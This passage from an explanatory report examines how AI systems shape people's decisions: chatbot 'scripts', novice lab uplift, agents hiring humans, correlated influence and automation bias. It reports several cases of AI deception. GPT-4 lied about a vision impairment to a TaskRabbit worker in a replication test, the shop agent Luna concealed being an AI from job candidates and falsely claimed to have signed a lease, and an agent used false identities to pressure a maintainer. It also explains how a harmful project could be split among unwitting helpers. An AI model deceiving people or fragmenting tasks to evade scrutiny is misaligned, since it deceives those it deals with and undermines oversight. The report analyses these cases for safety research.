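| Value judgments, as when a user lets Claude decide who is in the wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
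| Actions, as when a user has Claude make personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, and the rarest is severe action distortion, in which a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. The moderate level, which about one conversation in 113 reached, is closer to the "what next?" loop because it includes users who repeatedly ask what they should do. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

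The clearest examples of the loop involved romantic messages. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before replying. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change, then came straight back for the next one. Across the whole action category, users mostly returned for help with one decision after another rather than handing over steadily larger ones, although a substantial number of conversations did escalate. Anthropic stresses that these users sought the scripts and that Claude did not push them to give up control.

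Some users regretted sending the messages almost immediately, because the words did not feel like their own or had damaged a relationship. Users who ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements because of false beliefs mostly did not regret it, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. A bad result can therefore alert someone to a bad script, but a person with a delusion may interpret it as further evidence for the delusion.

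Users' ratings followed the same pattern. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average once users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Collecting ratings later would therefore still miss many of the false beliefs.

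Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts, they generated up to 32 answers and picked the one the model scored highest. This had little effect on the rate of disempowering answers, so ordinary preference training may leave the problem largely unchanged.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

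The rates are rough. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. *Who's in Charge?* covers only Claude, and Anthropic was examining its own product, although the paper was accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Delegation is also not always harmful, since people sensibly leave many decisions to doctors.

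The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow a plan from one week to the next. This is the most important limit for long projects. Someone who regretted a message and never returned would also not appear among the actualised cases. The researchers therefore think the rates of actualised cases are probably a lower bound.

### Novices with AI help in a laboratory

Anyone can send a message that a chatbot wrote, but many projects include steps that an unskilled person will get wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice makes up for the missing skill. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Both groups worked on a series of practical biology tasks over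 eight weeks, without human guidance.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The models had looked capable on written and computer-based tasks. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

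Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the simplified model's terms, the novices missed too many failures. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so they did not lack advice. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, novices who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

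So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. People with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models have also improved since the trial, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Better ways of delivering advice could matter as much as better models. The developers of LabOS, a system that watches the user's work through smart glasses and warns of mistakes as they happen, claim that complete beginners matched an experienced researcher within a week. OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), which relays the claim, mentions no control group. If the claim is true, it would suggest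 that novices in the trial struggled partly because they had to describe their problems to a chatbot.

Practical difficulty gives some protection against dangerous projects that require hands-on skill. It does much less to stop a plan that consists of sending messages, filling in forms and making payments, because almost anyone can carry out those steps and they rarely fail in a way that makes the person stop.

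### Judging a plan by its steps

Each step of a bad plan can work as intended, so a person who checks only whether each step worked will reliably carry out the plan.

People can judge a plan from its steps when the effects of the steps simply add up. If a chatbot plans 21 meals and each costs less than £5, the week's food will cost less than £105. Judging a plan this way becomes difficult when the effect of one step depends on the others.

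Suppose three people at a small charity independently check every payment. Each misses one bad payment in ten, so only one in a thousand gets past all three. The charity's director asks a chatbot how to save time, and it suggests dropping one of the checks. A few months later it suggests dropping another, and then the last.

| Checks left | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
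| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 100% |

Each suggestion saves about the same time, but dropping the last check lets through a hundred times as many extra bad payments as dropping the first. If the woman judges the third suggestion by how well the first went, she will badly underestimate the risk.

Neither she nor the chatbot has to intend this result. If the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations, it may have answered three separate questions about saving time without having a plan to remove all the checks. In that case, asking it for the full plan at the start would not have revealed the problem, because no full plan existed.

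Slow drift is also hard to notice when people compare each step only with the one before. Raising the limit for unchecked payments from £100 to £110 seems trivial, but 40 increases of 10% bring it to about £4,500. Earlier steps can remove the people who would have objected to later ones. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions compound because people who act on them end up in circumstances that reflect those distortions. For example, someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice has one fewer person to consult about the next decision.

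A long plan gives people many chances to notice a problem. If a person has a 5% chance of noticing it at each of 40 steps, they have an 87% chance of noticing it by the end, but only a 40% chance within the first ten steps. Some steps may be impossible to undo by the time the person notices. The calculation also assumes that the chances are independent, but someone who overlooks a problem at the first step may overlook it for the same reason at the fortieth.

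Judging a step by the situation it leaves is safer than judging it by how much it changes. The charity could decide in advance that two people must always check each payment, whatever reason is given for changing this. The woman could also accept only steps that leave her able to finish the job without the chatbot, much like the strictest form of approval in MONA. Both rules would exclude some good plans, and neither helps if she never thinks to set it. A person or chatbot that has taken no part in the project can sometimes point out what she has missed, as Gemini did for Allan Brooks.

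Developers also have trouble detecting harmful plans. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Even reviewing all of one user's conversations would not reveal a plan if different people carried out its steps, and someone hired for a single task may never learn what the others are doing.

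## Hiring and recruiting human helpers

A long project can also draw in people who never use the AI system. Some are paid, some volunteer, and some don't know that an AI is behind the request. In the best-known example, news spread in March 2023 that GPT-4 had hired someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied to them.

### The TaskRabbit test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. ARC wanted to know whether the model could acquire resources, make copies of itself and cope with new obstacles. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues call these abilities together "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023).

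One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to Boing Boing (2023), the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to help with one. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker helped.

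The model wrote the messages and invented the lie, but ARC's staff did much of the other work. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay based on ARC's six-page record of the test, points out that ARC gave the model the means to pay. ARC's web page said the model went to the TaskRabbit site and created the task. According to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, by the same critic, a note visible only when readers hovered over the text contradicted this. The model could not use the site freely, and ARC's staff operated it on the model's behalf. Vice adds that ARC tested a different version from the one OpenAI released.

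The episode suggests that a model that could manage only about four minutes' worth of software work could write a convincing lie when someone else handled the account and the money. The worker had even asked the right question, and a reply of three short sentences satisfied them. People often retell the episode as if an AI had found, hired, paid and deceived a worker by itself, which overstates what happened. A single exchange is also not enough to estimate how often such a lie would work.

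### RentAHuman

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. An agent can search for workers, post a task and pay through software interfaces, without anyone opening the website. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported more than 81,000 registered workers soon after the launch, but only about 80 active agents. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

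The number of registrations is a poor measure of how much work people did. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. These offered about 12,000 places for workers, and requesters had filled almost none of them. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no workers. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. An Ars Technica reporter also earned nothing, according to *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

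Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) reports that a researcher who had downloaded the platform's unprotected data told the German newspaper Die Zeit that every profile showed zero bookings and that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This account is second-hand, and Artificial Studio sells AI tools. "Zero" may also be slightly too strong, since Mehta and Deshkumar found a few dozen listings with an assigned worker. Liteplo's claim of $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue, on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, doesn't establish that anyone did a job, because 2,000 workers paying the site's $10 monthly verification fee would bring in that much.

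It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through the software interfaces. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, but a person can write a script to do this. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined a later snapshot from 31 May. Of 779 listings that advertised a task, 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from only 20 display names. Such labels are unreliable, because in February nearly every listing was labelled "human", including all those posted by software. Two rival marketplaces had one listing in total in May.

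The jobs ranged from stunts to fraud. The first two jobs in the table come from The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* and the rest from Mehta and Deshkumar.

| Task | Pay offered |
|---|---|
| Hold a sign in public saying that an AI paid for it | $100 |
| Take photos of things an AI might find fascinating | $5 |
| Photograph a glacier, with GPS data attached | $10 |
| Design a robot body for an agent that "needs" one | $90 |
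| Follow a social media account | $1 each, for up to 500 people |
| Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts | $12–15 each, for up to 100 people |
| Pose as someone else in job interviews and team meetings | $60 an hour |

The median pay was $25 per worker. The typical listing drew 29 applications, so there was no shortage of willing workers. One listing that sought help with the one-time codes people use to log in to accounts drew 79, even though it looked like an attempt to break into them. Some applicants may not have read the listing closely, and an application doesn't show that someone would have done the job. Still, the platform failed mainly because it lacked serious employers. By December 2026 RentAHuman was inviting visitors to "hire humans for any task", a pitch that suits human customers as well as agents.

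### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, offers better evidence of what an agent can do as an employer. It told an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, to open a shop and make a profit, and gave it $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and a three-year lease. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games.

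Luna advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Pirate Wires, whose reporters visited the shop, counts three employees hired this way. Fortune (2026) describes a similar process at a café, where a lead agent screened applicants, interviewed them and made an offer to a barista. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them. GPT-4 had also concealed that it was an AI from the TaskRabbit worker, but it did so by inventing a disability, which is a more serious deception than staying silent.

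PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna, early on, tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while choosing a country from a menu, and claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary. Luna also mishandled an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy that should have dealt with this, but the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory, so for months it both issued warnings and told staff not to worry about lateness.

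Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own policies. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* relays a report by Time that Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a member of Andon's staff asked whether the worker was "really the right fit", a question that Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, admitted was leading. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out, although headlines described the worker as the first human fired by an AI.

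The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, an average of nearly $7,800 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a September visit by a reporter who found no customers. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, the local journalist Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. This possible motive is a reason to treat Andon's account with caution, although a company seeking only to impress people would be unlikely to publicise a forgotten handbook.

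Luna recruited people but struggled to manage them. Advertising a job, interviewing applicants and making an offer are each short tasks, and applicants have good reason to keep the process moving. Supervising someone for months requires remembering past decisions and acting without being asked. Petersson told Business Insider that agents often fail to act without a direct prompt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. By then Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR had estimated at about 12 hours.

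### What recruitment requires

Hiring people through RentAHuman would often be cheap. Forty jobs at the median rate would cost $1,000. A chatbot has no money of its own, so somebody has to provide it, as ARC and Andon Labs did. Volunteers need a cause, and some users already spread and preserve chatbot personas without pay because they believe the personas matter.

Hiring also depends on who is making the request. In YeckehZaare's snapshot, 31% of the task listings asked workers to prove their identity, while the workers had no reliable way to find out who was hiring them. An anonymous client may be able to hire someone for a $10 errand, but a lease or an employment contract requires a legal person. Andon Labs, rather than Luna, formally employs the shop's staff. People can also refuse a stranger. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used false identities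 to press a software maintainer, who refused.

A harmful project would also need tasks small enough to look innocent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects. Mehta and Deshkumar describe how work could be divided so that no helper sees the whole project. One worker creates verified accounts and another uses them to pose as somebody in a job, and neither knows the other exists. Their seven simple screening rules caught every listing they had labelled as abusive, with one false alarm, but they wrote the rules after labelling those same listings. The rules would also miss a task that looks harmless on its own.

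Dividing the work has a cost, because every extra helper is another person who might talk. If each of *n* helpers independently has a probability *p* of becoming suspicious and alerting someone, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of ten helpers has a 2% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 18%. If the organiser splits the same work among 50 people who are just as likely to talk, that chance rises to 64%. It would stay at 18% only if the smaller tasks looked so innocent that each person's chance of talking fell to 0.4%. The organiser would also have five times as many people to pay, answer and keep track of.

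### Keeping track of the parts

Suppose a project needs one person to rent a storage unit, another to deliver equipment and a third to install it. If the delivery slips by a day, the organiser has to rebook the installer, make sure the unit will be open and check that the right boxes arrived. Each message is easy to write, but a system that no longer has a record of the installer won't detect that the booking needs to change.

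Recruitment therefore requires more long-horizon ability than persuasion does. A chatbot can get someone to sign a petition within seven minutes and needs no memory of the conversation afterwards. A group of helpers is useful only if something continues to collect their work, notice what is missing and decide what to do next. Luna lost track of a rule it had written for a handful of employees in one shop, so an agent with similar weaknesses would probably have great trouble running a secret project with dozens of strangers.

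Ordinary software can supply some of this persistence. GroundAssist, an automated system on RentAHuman, posted at least seven jobs asking people to phone an organisation and report the answers to a web address. A program collected the results, apparently without human review. This works when the jobs are alike and none depends on another, because the program only has to match answers to questions. Software can also send workers repeated reminders. Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, quotes a worker put off by "incessant messages from an AI employer". But a program that only collects results and sends reminders cannot decide what to do when a delivery is late.

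A committed user can coordinate human helpers across many conversations with a chatbot. She can keep a list of who is doing what, paste it into each new conversation and ask the chatbot whom to contact next. The chatbot drafts the advertisement, the instructions and the reply to a helper who has doubts. She sends them under her own name and pays the helpers with her own card. Even a stateless chatbot with a short time horizon could take part in such a project, because the user meets all the requirements that it cannot. Her helpers would also have less reason for suspicion than the TaskRabbit worker, since their employer really is a person.

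There appears to be no well-documented case of a user hiring a group of people for a project that a chatbot had chosen. If one occurred, the helpers would provide little protection, because each would see only a small job for an ordinary customer. Only the user would know how the jobs fitted together, and if she trusted the chatbot's judgment over her own, nobody would be checking the whole plan.

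## The same model in millions of conversations

Coordinating dozens of hired helpers is hard, but people who take advice from the same chatbot can act alike without anyone recruiting them. Influence is correlated when it pushes many people the same way because they consult the same model. The push on each person can be too small to notice.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Three years earlier it had 100 million. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app has a billion users a month and that Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in 2025. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once or twice, so these figures are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones.

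Many of these people use whichever version the company gives them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for everyone on its Free and Go plans within a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. If a new version answers questions about debt or divorce a little differently, the change reaches hundreds of millions of people within days. A company can correct a fault just as quickly, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that made the model's answers too flattering.

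### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose a million people each decide how much money to keep for emergencies, and each is typically wrong by £1,000. If their errors are independent, some people keep too much, others keep too little, and the errors largely cancel in the average. Errors that people share do not cancel. If *s* is the typical size of one error (its standard deviation), *n* is the number of people and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of the average error is

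s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

The formula comes from the variance of the total error, which is the sum of *s²* for each person and *rs²* for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that is the average's typical error. A million people form nearly a trillion ordered pairs, so even a tiny correlation makes the pair terms add up to more than the individual terms.

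| Correlation (*r*) | Typical error of the average | In the savings example | Total for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *s*/1,000 | £1 | £1 million |
| 0.0001 | about *s*/100 | £10 | £10 million |
| 0.01 | *s*/10 | £100 | £100 million |

If each error has a part that everyone shares and a part specific to one person, *r* is the proportion of the variance that comes from the shared part. At a correlation of 0.01, 99% of the variance is personal, so someone who examined a few cases would almost certainly miss the shared part. Averaging over more people doesn't remove it, so a million such errors average out no better than 100 independent ones.

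Correlated beliefs can also be a benefit, as when a chatbot correctly tells a hundred million people that a vaccine is safe. Newspapers, schools and search engines push many people the same way too, so the important comparison is between a chatbot's shared errors and those of the sources it replaces.

### Correlated is not the same as coordinated

Copies of a model can push people in the same direction without communicating. They use the same weights, so they tend to give similar answers to similar questions, including similar mistakes. This differs from coordination, in which copies would adjust to one another in pursuit of a common goal, either by exchanging messages or by each working out what the others would do.

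A bias and a coordinated effort respond differently to obstacles. Suppose a chatbot tends to advise customers of a small bank to move their savings elsewhere. If enough of them do so in the same week, the bank could fail, although every answer was only about one person's savings. If the bank offers better terms and the advice no longer makes sense, a chatbot with a mere bias would stop giving it, while chatbots coordinating to ruin the bank would look for another way.

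The push would therefore resemble a plan if the answers kept changing in whatever way made the same outcome likely, if different users received different tasks that fitted together, or if the advice depended on what earlier users had already done. Correlated influence alone makes the push larger but doesn't adjust it to reach a particular outcome.

### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and one another in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a motto for a social media page, and had it answer each request 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and analysed 25 in detail. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated a similarity score, which is close to 1 if the answers are nearly the same.

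When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even with settings that allowed a lot of randomness. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise phone cases.

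Jiang and colleagues found one way that training could contribute, though they do not establish the cause. Reward models often gave different scores to answers that people considered about equally good. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to prefer one good answer over the others.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the similarity scores are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.11. Two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a subject and usually a style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request that expressed different ideas still scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial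 Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though much less than the original comparison suggested.

Neither team measured how similar people's own answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may have reproduced a human habit rather than narrowed the range of human ideas. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

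A shared bias on political questions matters much more than a shared favourite metaphor. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 kinds of writing request taken from real conversations to make nearly 2.5 million prompts. All the models tested showed very similar biases on the vast majority of issues. *IssueBench* is better evidence for correlated influence than *Artificial Hivemind* because it measures which side the answers favour.

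### Writing with a slanted assistant

A bias in a model's text matters only if it affects people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 when they paused typing, and a hidden instruction made the suggestions argue for one side. The suggestions shifted both the opinions in people's posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

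Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*. A writing assistant can influence people by making some views easier to express than others, whereas a persuader normally composes a message for an audience. The assistant's bias may also be accidental and unknown to the developer.

Mor Naaman, who worked on that experiment, and his team later tested more than 2,500 people on subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing. People who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who accepted none of the suggested text also shifted. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

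Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that warning people before or after the task that the AI was biased did not reduce the effect. In the experiment on political conversations, by contrast, a short warning roughly halved the persuasive effect. One possible reason is that people examine an argument in a conversation more critically than a phrase that helps them finish a sentence.

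*Reactive Writers* (2026) provides some evidence for this explanation, from interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then built on what they had read. They did not notice the AI's influence and felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

The researchers in the opinion experiments gave the AI a strong slant, so the half-point shift probably overstates the effect of an ordinary assistant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on AI than among those who wrote without it. The comparison involved only about 70 people, and it measured their essays rather than their beliefs. Still, if many people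 publish such essays, readers will see less disagreement than there is.

### Changes among real users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of convergence outside the laboratory. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

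The diversity of these concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Such abrupt turns are harder to explain by gradual changes in who used the site or what was in the news.

The evidence for individual users is weaker. Among the most active 1%, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why diversity fell. People might have started using a new version for different tasks, and what they type into a chatbot is an imperfect guide to what they believe. The results are an early sign of homogenisation, but they do not show that it has happened.

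The researchers' explanation is a feedback loop. People tell a model what they think, its developer trains it on what they said, and people then take its answers as independent confirmation. In effect, they count their own opinions twice. The mathematical version has *N* participants, one of them an AI. If *λ₁* is how much weight the AI gives each person's belief and *λ₂* is how much weight each person gives the AI's, the group becomes permanently confident of something false when

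(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With a billion people, far smaller weights would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. The same could hold for the AI. If it divides a total weight of one equally among its users, the weight it gives each user, *λ₁*, is 1/(*N* − 1). The condition then becomes *λ₂* > 1, which means people would have to trust the model more than themselves.

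People may not usually defer to an AI on simple tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed theirs about a third of the time. Even so, working with a biased AI made their own judgments more biased. People may defer more on subjects they know little about, and those are the subjects they have most reason to ask about.

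### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, can leave a group worse off even when the algorithm gives each user better advice. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed how this could happen when competing firms use the same algorithm to rank job applicants.

Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one of whom is unsuitable. A shared algorithm ranks her first 5% of the time, second 20% and last 75%. The firms' own interviewers are slightly less accurate, ranking her first 6% of the time, second 22% and last 72%.

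If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever it ranks her first or second, which is 25% of the time. If each relies on its own interviewers, the firm that chooses first hires her 6% of the time. Otherwise the second firm compares her with the one suitable applicant left, and its interviewers wrongly prefer her 17% of the time. The chance that either firm hires her is

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.17 = 0.22, or 22%.

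The less accurate interviewers do better as a group because the second firm makes a fresh judgment instead of repeating the first firm's error, as it would with a shared algorithm.

The loss in this example is small, and a more accurate algorithm could remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models. Hiring also limits the damage because two firms cannot hire the same person. Other decisions may have no similar limit. For example, all of a bank's customers can try to withdraw their money on the same day.

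### What pulls the other way

Differences between users reduce the correlation. A person who describes her income, children and fears gets a more individual answer than one who types a single line. Wording also matters. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and few people asking for advice word their questions this way.

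Sycophancy pushes users apart. Suppose opinion on some policy runs from 0 to 100, with half the population on each side of 50. Sycophancy moves everyone five points further from 50, and the model's bias moves everyone up by one. Half the population moves up six points and the other half moves down four, so the average rises by one. The sycophancy would be much easier to see in individual conversations, although only the bias changes the average.

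The effects of sycophancy cancel out in the average only when opinion is evenly divided. If 70% of people start above 50, the same sycophancy raises the average by two points, more than the bias does. A sycophantic model can therefore strengthen a majority view even if it has no bias toward either side.

Competition between models reduces this error if their biases differ. Suppose the correlation between users of the same model is 0.01 and four models each serve a quarter of the public. If the models' biases are unrelated, the typical error of the average falls from 0.1*s* to 0.05*s*. If half of the shared variance is common to all four models, it falls only to about 0.08*s*. IssueBench results suggest that real models are closer to the second case.

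People also talk to friends, read the news and see how their decisions turn out. These are probably the strongest protection against a model's influence, especially on everyday matters where bad advice soon has visible results. Friends and journalists offer less protection if they consult the same models, since opinions that seem independent may then come from the same source. Opinions also tend to drift back after a single conversation with a model, but daily users are influenced in the same direction again.

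### Measuring the net effect

An experiment could show how these forces balance. A company could randomly assign users to different models for several months, with a comparison group who agree to use none, and survey everyone's opinions and decisions outside the chat. The analysis would need to cover both the average and the spread of opinion. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such an experiment, but suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

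| Change among users compared with non-users | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Average moves and spread narrows | A shared bias draws people towards one view |
| Average stays the same and spread widens | Sycophancy pushes people apart |
| Average stays the same and spread narrows | Cautious answers draw people towards the middle |
| Neither changes | Other influences outweigh the chatbot |

The experiment would have to be large. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, reliably detecting a one-point shift takes about 10,000 people in each group. That is far more than most academic studies can recruit, but less than a thousandth of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Releasing an update in some randomly chosen regions before others would also show whether the effect spreads to people who do not use the chatbot.

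Researchers also need to estimate *r* for questions that affect what people do. They could collect real requests for advice in users' own words, put them to several models and to human advisers, and record what each answer recommends. If the models' mistakes were no more alike than the advisers', replacing human advice with AI advice would not make errors more correlated.

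## Institutions that rely on AI advice

An organisation that adopts one AI system can repeat the same error across thousands of cases. Suppose a city's benefits office starts using a system that reads each claim and recommends whether to pay it. Caseworkers check every recommendation and find that about one in twenty is wrong. A new version cuts this to one in a hundred. Caseworkers now rarely find an error, so the office halves the time it allows for checks, then halves it again. New caseworkers never learn to assess a claim from scratch, and experienced ones get out of practice. After a few years the office follows the system in nearly every case, although nobody decided that it should and the system never sought influence.

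A more accurate system can let more errors through if people check its advice less carefully. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and caseworkers catch 90% of the errors. Then 0.5% of claims have an uncaught error. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong but inattentive caseworkers catch just 20% of the errors, the figure rises to 0.8%. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) supports the idea. It found that people relied on wrong advice more often when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

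Overruling the advice can also become costly for the person who does it. A caseworker who wrongly overrules the system has to explain herself, whereas one who wrongly follows it can blame the system. Let *B* be the cost to her of wrongly overruling, *b* the cost of wrongly following, and *q* the chance, in her view, that the advice is wrong. She protects herself best by overruling only when

q > B / (B + b).

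If wrongly overruling an AI's advice would be nine times as bad for a decision-maker as wrongly following it, she will follow advice that she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong. The effort of overruling also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels for data and corrected its mistakes less often when doing so took extra work.

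### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, such as when a caseworker misses a fraudulent claim because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, such as when a caseworker refuses a valid claim because the system recommended refusal.

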